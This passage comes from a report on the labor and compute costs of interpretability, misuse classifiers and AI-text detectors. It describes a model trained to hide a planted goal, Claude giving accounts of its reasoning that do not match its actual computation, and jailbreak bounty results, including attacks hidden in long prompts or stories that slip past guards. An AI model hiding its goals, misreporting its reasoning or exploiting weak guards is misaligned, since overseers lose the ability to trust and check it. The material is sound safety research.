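hours = latents labeled × hours per label + behaviors × prompts per behavior × hours per trace

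Larger models need larger dictionaries, so labeling a whole dictionary in advance takes more work as models grow. Labeling only the latents that appear in a graph avoids most of that work, but each additional behavior studied still adds work. A new base model needs a new dictionary, so much of the work has to be repeated.

### Chinchilla and the multiple-choice question

Before researchers had dictionaries of this size, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test on a large model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice test once it knows which answer is right. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, while the large model did so 68% of the time.

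Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one block that processes each token separately, for a total of 5,200 parts. The researchers calculated how much each part directly raised the score of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions, and found that 45 parts accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of these 45 parts with the ones they had produced for a second question. Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the second question.

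Finding the important parts therefore worked about as well on a large model as on small ones, but explaining what they did was harder. Some heads attended to the correct letter, and the researchers guessed that these heads used a general notion of "the Nth item in a list". On ordinary questions labeled A to D, the researchers could compress the information these heads compare into three dimensions without hurting performance. But when they relabeled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently also used something specific to A, B, C and D.

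Lieberum and colleagues also could not explain why the two parts with the largest direct effect mattered much less when swapped individually. They left most of the earlier computation unexplored, including how Chinchilla identified the correct answer. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate it.

### Hours per prompt in 2025

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits in a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few" means three, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the work came to about 12 hours per satisfying explanation.

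Each graph explains one output token. At three hours per token, a full account of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. An analyst would instead choose a few important tokens, but would first need to identify them.

Even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There are several reasons for this:

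- **Reconstruction error.** The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and left an error of 21.7%. In one test, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.
- **Attention.** The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it.
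- **Inactive latents.** A model may give an answer because something suppressed a latent that would have prevented it. The graphs show only active latents by default.

The Chinchilla problem recurs because of the gap in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer to a latent that responds to tokens following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model picked 1945. The researchers found three latents by hand that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these mattered. The rest of their explanation is conjecture, and the behavior was still not easy to interpret after two years of better tools.

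Some of the labor also seems to grow with the number of latents in the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent that was active on all twelve. They also found that latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. An analyst with a larger transcoder may therefore have more latents to group by hand, since none of the automated grouping methods the team tried was good enough.

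Larger dictionaries didn't make the graphs more faithful either. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of interventions in the real model. One layer after an intervention, the real model and the simplified model behind the graph responded fairly similarly, but the differences compounded over later layers. Errors in the magnitude of the effects were worse with larger dictionaries, even though reconstruction improved.

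### A planted goal

Interpretability is useful for safety if it helps an analyst find something that a model's answers conceal. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but interpretability methods uncovered latents related to it.

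Because the goal was planted, the researchers could tell that the latents were relevant. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is a goal to find. An analyst who finds no suspicious latent has shown only that this search found none, just as when a critic reports no bugs in a large codebase. Anthropic claims only that such methods might help "with future refinement".

### Labels written by language models

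Language models can take over much of the reading. In the approach that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 writes a label for a unit of the network. It then predicts from the label alone how active the unit will be on each token of a text, and the score compares these predictions with the real activity. A good label needs both of the following:

recall = real activations that the label predicts / all real activations

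precision = predicted activations that are real / all predicted activations

Gao and colleagues object that the 2023 score depends mostly on recall, which is why the overly broad label "stop" scored well. They tried a method that uses much less compute and describes a latent by short patterns of words with blanks. It builds the patterns from up to 16 activations and measures recall on another 16. The patterns reached 97% precision and 56% recall for one latent, but only 6% precision and 5% recall for another, so a method this simple can't replace labels in ordinary English.

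Stronger models seem to make better graders. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a label fits the text on which a latent is active, and found that the models of 2024 could make this judgment more accurately than earlier ones. This gives some support to the shared-progress view, but the researchers had picked latents with straightforward meanings for this test. The rating also covers only text on which the latent is active, so the label "stop" would probably do well on it too.

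A year later, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels generally more reliable than automated ones, though they sometimes used the automated labels as a starting point. When the team studied addition, it could check each latent against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which revealed many errors in the labels people had based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labeled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A latent related to refusing requests has no complete list of cases to check against, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

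### The price of 16 million labels

OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 has 16.8 million latents. If a person spent one minute labeling each one, the job would take 280,000 hours, or about 140 working years.

A language model could label the latents far more cheaply. If it read 20 passages of 64 tokens for each latent, it would process 1,280 tokens per label and about 21.5 billion for the whole dictionary, roughly half as many as OpenAI used to train the dictionary. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading the passages would cost about an eighth of a cent per label and $21,500 in total. At ten times that price, the total would still be only $215,000.

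Checking precision is far more expensive, because most latents are almost never active. If 32 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on one token in 525,000. A grader would have to read 8.4 million tokens of ordinary text per latent to find 16 activations. At the same assumed price, this would cost $8.40 per latent and about $141 million for the dictionary. A grader can save most of that money by searching for text that fits the label, but it then finds only the mistakes in the text it retrieves.

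Writing labels and checking them also grow at different rates. Under the assumptions of the earlier rough estimate for single-layer dictionaries, a hundredfold increase in training compute means ten times as many labels, so b is about 0.5. Labeling could easily keep pace, since it would take a shrinking share of compute. The full check also needs ten times as many tokens per latent, because each latent is active more rarely. Total checking therefore grows a hundredfold, so b is about 1 and checking would take a constant share of a fast-growing compute budget.

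### Automating the trace

Researchers have also begun to automate the reading of whole graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five variations that keep the sentence structure but change the names. A variation of the Dallas prompt, for example, might name a city in another state. A latent that stays active across the variations probably responds to the structure, and one that disappears probably responds to a name. The test model, Gemma-2-2B, has only 2 billion parameters, and the method does not explain attention.

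Longer texts are another obstacle. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs over whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions, followed by questions that each depended on one paragraph. A request for a sonnet raised the poetry paragraph's share of influence in the graph by only 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The change was in the right direction, but an analyst who didn't already know the answer could easily miss it.

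Anyone outside the large AI companies also depends on published tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, but each model needs its own trained transcoder. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), an October study of how language models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, annotated such graphs automatically. The models it mainly evaluated lacked either open weights or compatible transcoders, so the researchers traced three small open models instead. One of those had no transcoder either, so they replaced it with a similar model from a later generation. The researchers say that their graphs describe recurring concepts and don't establish causes.

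### Asking the model to explain itself

Interpreting a model would take much less labor if the model could accurately describe its own computation. Anthropic compared Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 with a trace of the computation. The trace showed parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

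Written reasoning can be misleading in the same way. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the trace contained the intermediate steps it had written down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the trace showed no evidence of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

A correct answer doesn't verify the model's explanation of its method, since 95 is right whichever method the model used. A trace can check the explanation, but takes so much labor that a developer could check only a small sample of a model's explanations. Training a separate model to translate activations into words wouldn't remove the difficulty. People can judge whether a description sounds plausible, but testing whether the activation does what the description claims requires an intervention.

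## The size and cost of deployed misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier only has to decide whether an exchange is dangerous, not explain how the model works. But it runs on every request, so the developer pays for it with each message, and even a modest cost per request can make it too expensive to deploy.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a separate guard model, usually a language model, which has to process all the text itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a model about as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of running the system.

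A cascade uses a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious:

cost per exchange = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the cascade costs about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43). The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. However, the second stage never receives the attacks that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches about 90% of all attacks.

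The third design, an activation probe, reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. A probe can work alone or as the first stage of a cascade.

### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of what misuse classifiers cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One classified the user's request, and the other scored the answer token by token so the system could stop it partway through.

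"Constitutional Classifiers" reports tests of two versions of a classifier system. The prototype's classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. About 183 active participants in a bounty program spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

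The second version used classifiers built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The guarded system refused over 95% of automated attacks of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the hours of human testing were spent on a different system from the one with the 0.38-point increase.

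A smaller classifier offers less protection. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. More training data also helped, so developers can partly make up for a classifier's smaller size by training it on more data.

### Four later systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first was their own implementation of the 2025 design, which judged answers without the requests that produced them, so a dangerous answer could pass if it used innocent names for chemicals. The second replaced that design's two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The third was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The fourth used a probe as its first stage and, for escalated exchanges, combined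 the probe's score with that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| System | Compute (older design = 100%) | High-risk failures found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

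A high-risk failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. Bounty testing can't rule out attacks that participants with more time, skill or rewards might find.

The small number of failures also leaves the ranking uncertain. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time, assuming failures are independent. The three later systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence that the newer designs helped than the results of any one system. The testing conditions also differed, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the bounty's questions and rewards changed partway through.

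Most of the compute savings came from updating the second-stage classifier and replacing the first stage with a probe. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the updated second stage alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so newer models and better engineering contributed more than the cascade. Replacing the first stage with a probe then cut compute by another factor of eight, as the formula predicts. The earlier cascade used 0.43 times the compute of its second stage, as in the example above. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the new cascade uses about 0.055 times the compute of its second stage.

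The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic says the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first system. But the 23.7% was measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more compute, so part of the drop may come from the change of model.

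The size of the drop in refusal rates also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in the 2026 comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

Even with these reservations, Anthropic's classifiers have kept pace on the cost-share measure, because their share of compute has fallen. But switching to a probe can't save as much again, because the first stage now uses almost no compute. Further savings have to come from escalating less traffic or using a second stage that needs less compute.

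### Why probes get relatively cheaper

A probe uses very little compute, and its share of the total falls as models grow. To see why, suppose a model has L layers and each layer's activation is a list of d numbers, where d is the width.

1. A linear probe that reads every layer multiplies each of the L × d numbers by a weight and adds up the results. This takes about 2Ld operations per token.
2. A standard layer of the model has about 12d² weights: 4d² in the attention part and 8d² in the part that processes each token separately.
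3. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the whole model needs about 24Ld² operations.
4. The probe's share is therefore 2Ld / 24Ld² = 1/(12d).

In a model with a width of 10,000, the probe adds one operation for every 120,000 that the model performs. This ratio depends only on the width, because the number of layers cancels out. If width grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, a model with eight times the parameters is twice as wide, and the probe's share of the computation halves.

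Unlike this simple design, some real models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes the probe's share of compute larger, though still tiny. The calculation also covers only running the probe, not rebuilding it for each new model. In a cascade, nearly all the compute goes to the second stage.

The probes that use the least compute may also be too simple. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An ordinary linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 90 tokens makes up only 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. In tests, this probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

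Taking the highest score in the prompt instead solves that problem, but a longer prompt then has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe that did this caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred design uses the highest weighted average of scores over any window of ten tokens. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

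Running the preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as a classifier. A cascade combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the difference was within the range of uncertainty, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

### How small a guard can be

Developers who can't read a model's activations need a separate guard, and many open ones are available. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and speed of several. Its accuracy score, F1, combines the share of dangerous items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The table shows the average F1 over three tasks: recognizing dangerous requests, dangerous answers and refusals.

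| Guard | Parameters | Mean F1 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 83.0 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.5 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 84.5 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | 81.7 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 84.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD | 1 billion | 82.9 | 27 ms |
| REALGUARD | 8 billion | 84.9 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner writes around 270 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. REALGUARD starts from GuardReasoner's weights, and further training replaces the written reasoning with a few steps of internal computation. A separate small model can write an explanation later if an auditor wants one. The 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate, so a guard can benefit from training on written reasoning without writing any when it runs.

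Size makes little difference in these results. The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 1.5 points higher. Qwen3Guard also has a middle category for controversial content, and counting that category as safe instead of unsafe raised the smallest version's score by 1.8 points, more than the extra parameters did.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, makes a stronger case for small classifiers. Its 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 score of 90.9 across seven sets of prompts, higher than every other model tested, including one with 27 billion parameters. The developers credit their training data, which pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones on the same topic. Training took eight hours on two graphics processors.

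The same guard did much worse in some languages, wrongly flagging 68.5% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger 4-billion-parameter version did slightly better, at 60.7% and 52.6%, but the developers attribute most of the problem to too few harmful examples in those languages.

Even smaller models, which are cheaper to run, can match some established guards. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models to copy the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model blocked 71% of harmful prompts, compared with 74% for Llama Guard 3, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. A model with just 66 million parameters blocked 77% and ran in about 24 milliseconds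 on an ordinary desktop processor, but it flagged 10% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

A guard can be smaller still if its task is easier. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's monitoring as a two-stage system. A fast first classifier checks only whether an exchange is about a high-risk topic, such as biology, and escalates those that are to a more expensive classifier, which judges whether they are dangerous. Recognizing biology is much easier than recognizing a disguised attack. But because the first stage also escalates every legitimate biology question, the system would save a lot on general traffic and very little on a service for biologists.

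### When the guard is weaker than the model

Most of these tests use short, plain requests, which a small model can read about as well as a large one. The risk grows when the guarded model can interpret something that the guard can't, such as a rare language, a code, or a request scattered across a long document, because an attacker can use it to get a request past the guard. This gap in ability could widen as guarded models improve, even if the guard stays as accurate on older tests.

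Kramár and colleagues' results show how large the gap can be. They gave the same instructions to three Gemini models of different strengths and used them as guards:

| Guard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 34% |
| Preferred probe | 9% | 3% | 42% |

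Flash Lite, the weakest model, did nearly as well as Flash on short attacks but missed about nine times as many long ones. A developer who tested only short requests might have chosen Flash Lite without noticing the problem. The strongest model, Pro, missed more attacks than Flash in all three tests. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions (7% of short ones, compared with 14% for Flash), so it may simply have had a higher threshold for flagging requests.

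A probe partly solves the problem of a guard being weaker than the model it guards, because it uses that model's own activations. If the model has decoded a coded request, its activations may contain the meaning, and the probe can use it without doing any decoding. When developers train a stronger model, a probe fitted to it can draw on the stronger model's abilities with almost no extra compute. Probes are therefore one of the clearest examples of a safety tool that could improve along with the system it guards.

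Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one built on Haiku 4.5. The two classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than either's did with the probe's. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, which is consistent with the earlier formula for shared mistakes.

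Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output, but a simple probe may miss evidence of danger that the model's activations contain. In the Google tests, the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, twice as many as Flash did. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. These results favor using a probe together with a capable second model.

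None of these studies establishes how large a classifier must be relative to the model it guards. Anthropic first used classifiers as large as the guarded model, then smaller ones, and then a smaller one that reads only 5.5% of traffic. It also changed the training data, the design and the guarded models over that period, so the effect of classifier size can't be isolated. To find a safe ratio, researchers would need to test several classifier sizes against several sizes of guarded model, using attacks that each guarded model can follow.

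### What a developer's own tests can show

Developers can see real traffic, the classifier's thresholds and the model's activations, which outsiders cannot, so their tests are the best available evidence on compute and refusals. Comparisons between versions of one company's classifier can also be informative, because the same team measures each version in much the same way. Cunningham and colleagues' table is good evidence that Anthropic can now screen for a few kinds of weapons with much less compute than before.

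That success may not carry over to other topics. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with chemical weapons, but many programmers ask questions that resemble preparations for a cyberattack. Covering more topics also adds false alarms. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic for one group of topics would refuse 0.5% if its developer added nine more groups with the same refusal rate and no overlap in the conversations refused. A larger share of traffic would also go to the expensive second stage.

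A developer that writes the rules, creates the training data and grades the results can also build the same mistake into all three. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors and concluded that 51.5% were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Some of its examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark labelled harmful. But the reviewers judged each case by the constitution that guided the guard's training. If that constitution wrongly permits something, the guard will let it through and the reviewers will count its answer as correct.

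## Field tests of detectors of AI-generated text and media

A journal editor or teacher who runs a detector of AI-generated text usually doesn't know which model, if any, wrote the text, whereas a developer who builds a misuse classifier knows which model the classifier protects. New models come out without warning, and people keep using the old ones.

Institutions already act on the results of these detectors. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS ran every submission to one of its tracks through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review.

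### How the detectors work

The statistical tests described earlier, which treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, usually measure perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the language model assigned to the token that came next. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. The test flags texts that score below a threshold, and it needs no labeled examples.

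A trained classifier is typically a small language model that developers train further, on texts labeled as human-written or machine-written, to estimate the chance that a machine wrote a given text. It learns whatever features separate the two groups in its training data. These may include patterns that only some models produce.

A prompted language model receives a text and an instruction to judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. It isn't trained for this task, so its accuracy depends on what it learned about human and machine writing in general.

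### Twenty-three model versions in scientific writing

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, published in October 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno tested what happens to trained classifiers as new models replace old ones. They used 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed:

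1. Each of 23 model versions compressed every abstract into bullet points and then expanded the points into a new abstract. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which released them between June 2023 and August 2026.
2. The researchers trained small detectors, with 125 million parameters, on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each.
3. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts from papers outside the training data.
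4. They counted how many rewrites of 791 other papers the detector caught.

A detector trained on the version it was screening caught nearly everything. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions, which is the normal situation just after a release, usually did well too. But it failed badly on two versions, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model with openly published weights:

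| Training data | Median of other versions | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version being screened | 99.9% caught (all 23 versions) | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Only the company's earlier versions | 95.4% caught (18 versions) | 26.6% | 3.8% |

Just before Muse-Glimmer, the same kind of detector had caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. An institution that tested its detector in July would have had no reason to expect the detection rate to collapse in August.

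A detector's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. An editor therefore can't drop rewrites by old versions from the training data while authors still use those versions.

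Differences in vocabulary predicted much of this. The researchers compared word frequencies in each pair of versions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). Across 253 pairs, the more two vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). The correlation was still −0.80 after the researchers accounted for release dates, companies and text length. A journal could measure a new model's vocabulary on the day of its release to see whether the journal's detector needed attention. This use is untested as a forecast, since the researchers calculated the correlation afterward.

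### What retraining recovers

Retraining on the new version alone recovers nearly all the lost detection, as the table shows. This takes only about 3,000 rewrites, which anyone with access to the new model can generate. The institution is exposed until someone retrains the detector. The 23 versions came from only three companies and were released about seven weeks apart on average.

The harder problem is to cover every version at once. Nakajima and Mizuno tried several ways of doing so, and the results for Muse-Glimmer show the trade-off:

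| Screen | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23 detectors with one joint threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Running the detectors side by side gives an author 23 chances to be wrongly flagged. If each detector had a 1% false alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, about 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³) would trigger at least one. The detectors often flagged the same abstracts, so the actual figure was lower, but it was still 11.9%. Every further version would add more false alarms.

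The single mixed detector kept false alarms low and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites across the 23 versions. But it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. Training on all the available rewrites with the same settings didn't solve this, as the detector then missed 37.9% and its results became unstable.

Retraining works, but each new generation of models makes general detection a little harder. The small detector may lack the capacity to learn 23 styles, in which case a larger one would help, but the study used only one size of neural detector, so it can't show whether this is the reason. A much simpler detector based on word frequencies also collapsed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer when trained only on earlier versions, which suggests that the collapse doesn't depend on the detector's design.

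### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

The researchers then tested Pangram, a commercial detector that NeurIPS and the journal PNAS Nexus use. They submitted 400 rewritten abstracts per model version and 5,000 human-written abstracts to Pangram 3.3.2, the company's default version in September 2026.

Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. The 95% interval for the true rate runs up to 0.11%, or about one in 900. This is an independent check of the kind of claim that detector companies often make about themselves. The result applies to carefully edited English abstracts by professional scientists, and doesn't show how often Pangram would wrongly flag a student who writes in a second language.

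Misses were far more common. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It missed about 32% overall, weighted by the number of papers in each field. The researchers counted a rewrite as caught even when Pangram labeled it only "AI-assisted", which favors Pangram.

Newer versions weren't generally harder for Pangram than older ones. GPT-5, which had defeated the researchers' own detectors when those were trained only on earlier versions, was among the easiest. By September 2026, GPT-5 had been public for a year, so Pangram had probably trained on its output, while Muse-Glimmer had been public for about a month. This pattern is consistent with a detector company catching up after a delay, but Pangram's training data isn't public, and the correlation with release date wasn't significant.

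Misses also differed by field:

| Field of the original paper | Rewrites missed |
|---|---|
| Health sciences | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 26.5% |

Only 40 of the 400 papers were in the health sciences, so the figure for that field is the least certain. The cause of the gap is unknown. If the gap is real, a medical researcher who secretly uses AI is less likely to be detected than a sociologist who does.

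### Frontier models as judges

A month later, *Frontier models need only one text* reported a far more encouraging result. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave 72 language models a document and asked who had written its prose and who had come up with its ideas. The models had no internet access, tools or sample texts. Each had to list the features that pointed to a person or a machine, quote the supporting passages, weigh the evidence, and estimate the share that AI had produced. The researchers counted an estimate of at least 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

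The researchers ran ten of the models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human texts. Pangram 4.1, a newer version than the one in the October study, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, and the company gave the project free credits, so Pangram's figures here carry less weight than those from the October test.

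To compare models over time, the researchers used a sample of 860 documents. The share on which a model judged both prose and ideas correctly, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI authorship, rose quickly:

| Model | Year | Both judgments correct | Prose judgment correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 59% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 91% | 94% |

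Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, accuracy on both judgments correlated with general capability at r = 0.94. Most of these models had no training in detection, so the improvement seems to be a by-product of general progress, which makes it a direct example of the shared-progress view.

Prompted models can also be affordable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its list price. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, cost about $195. An institution can switch to a better judge by changing the model it calls, but it still has to check the new one for false alarms.

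But all the judges worked on the same documents, so the correlation doesn't show how well each year's judges would do on that year's new text.

In the same study, accuracy on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the judges' training data ended was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. When asked which company's model had written a text, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including texts from two models released after it. It was right for only 20% of texts from eight other developers, often mistaking their models for Claude or GPT, so identifying which company's model wrote a text appears to be harder than recognizing that a model wrote it.

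The same skill partly overcomes a limit described earlier. A detector that has no information about the writer must sometimes accuse people who write like a machine, but one that recognizes a person's style should be less likely to mistake it for a machine's. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. However, this helps only people who have published a lot. Opus 5.5 named none of the authors of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, and most students are also unfamiliar to it.

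### Why the two studies disagree

In one study, a leading detector missed a third of machine-written abstracts, while in the other, detectors missed about 3% of machine-written texts with an even lower rate of false alarms. Much of the difference arises because the two studies use "machine-written" to mean different things.

Every machine text in the October study was a rewrite of a human abstract, with human ideas and findings underneath. The 97% figures in the November study are for texts in which a model supplied both the ideas and the prose. On human ideas in AI prose, the frontier models did worse:

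| Judge | Fully AI-generated texts missed | Human ideas in AI prose missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.7% | 18.7% |
| ProseLens, a trained detector | 6.1% | 54.3% |

Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram 4.1 on these texts because its developers define AI-edited text differently. The main comparison between Pangram and the frontier models therefore leaves out the task on which the October study found Pangram weak.

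Not all of these misses are serious. The November datasets count human text as AI prose if it passed through a language model at all, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. A judge could reasonably label such a text human. The October rewrites were much more thorough, so they should have been easier to detect.

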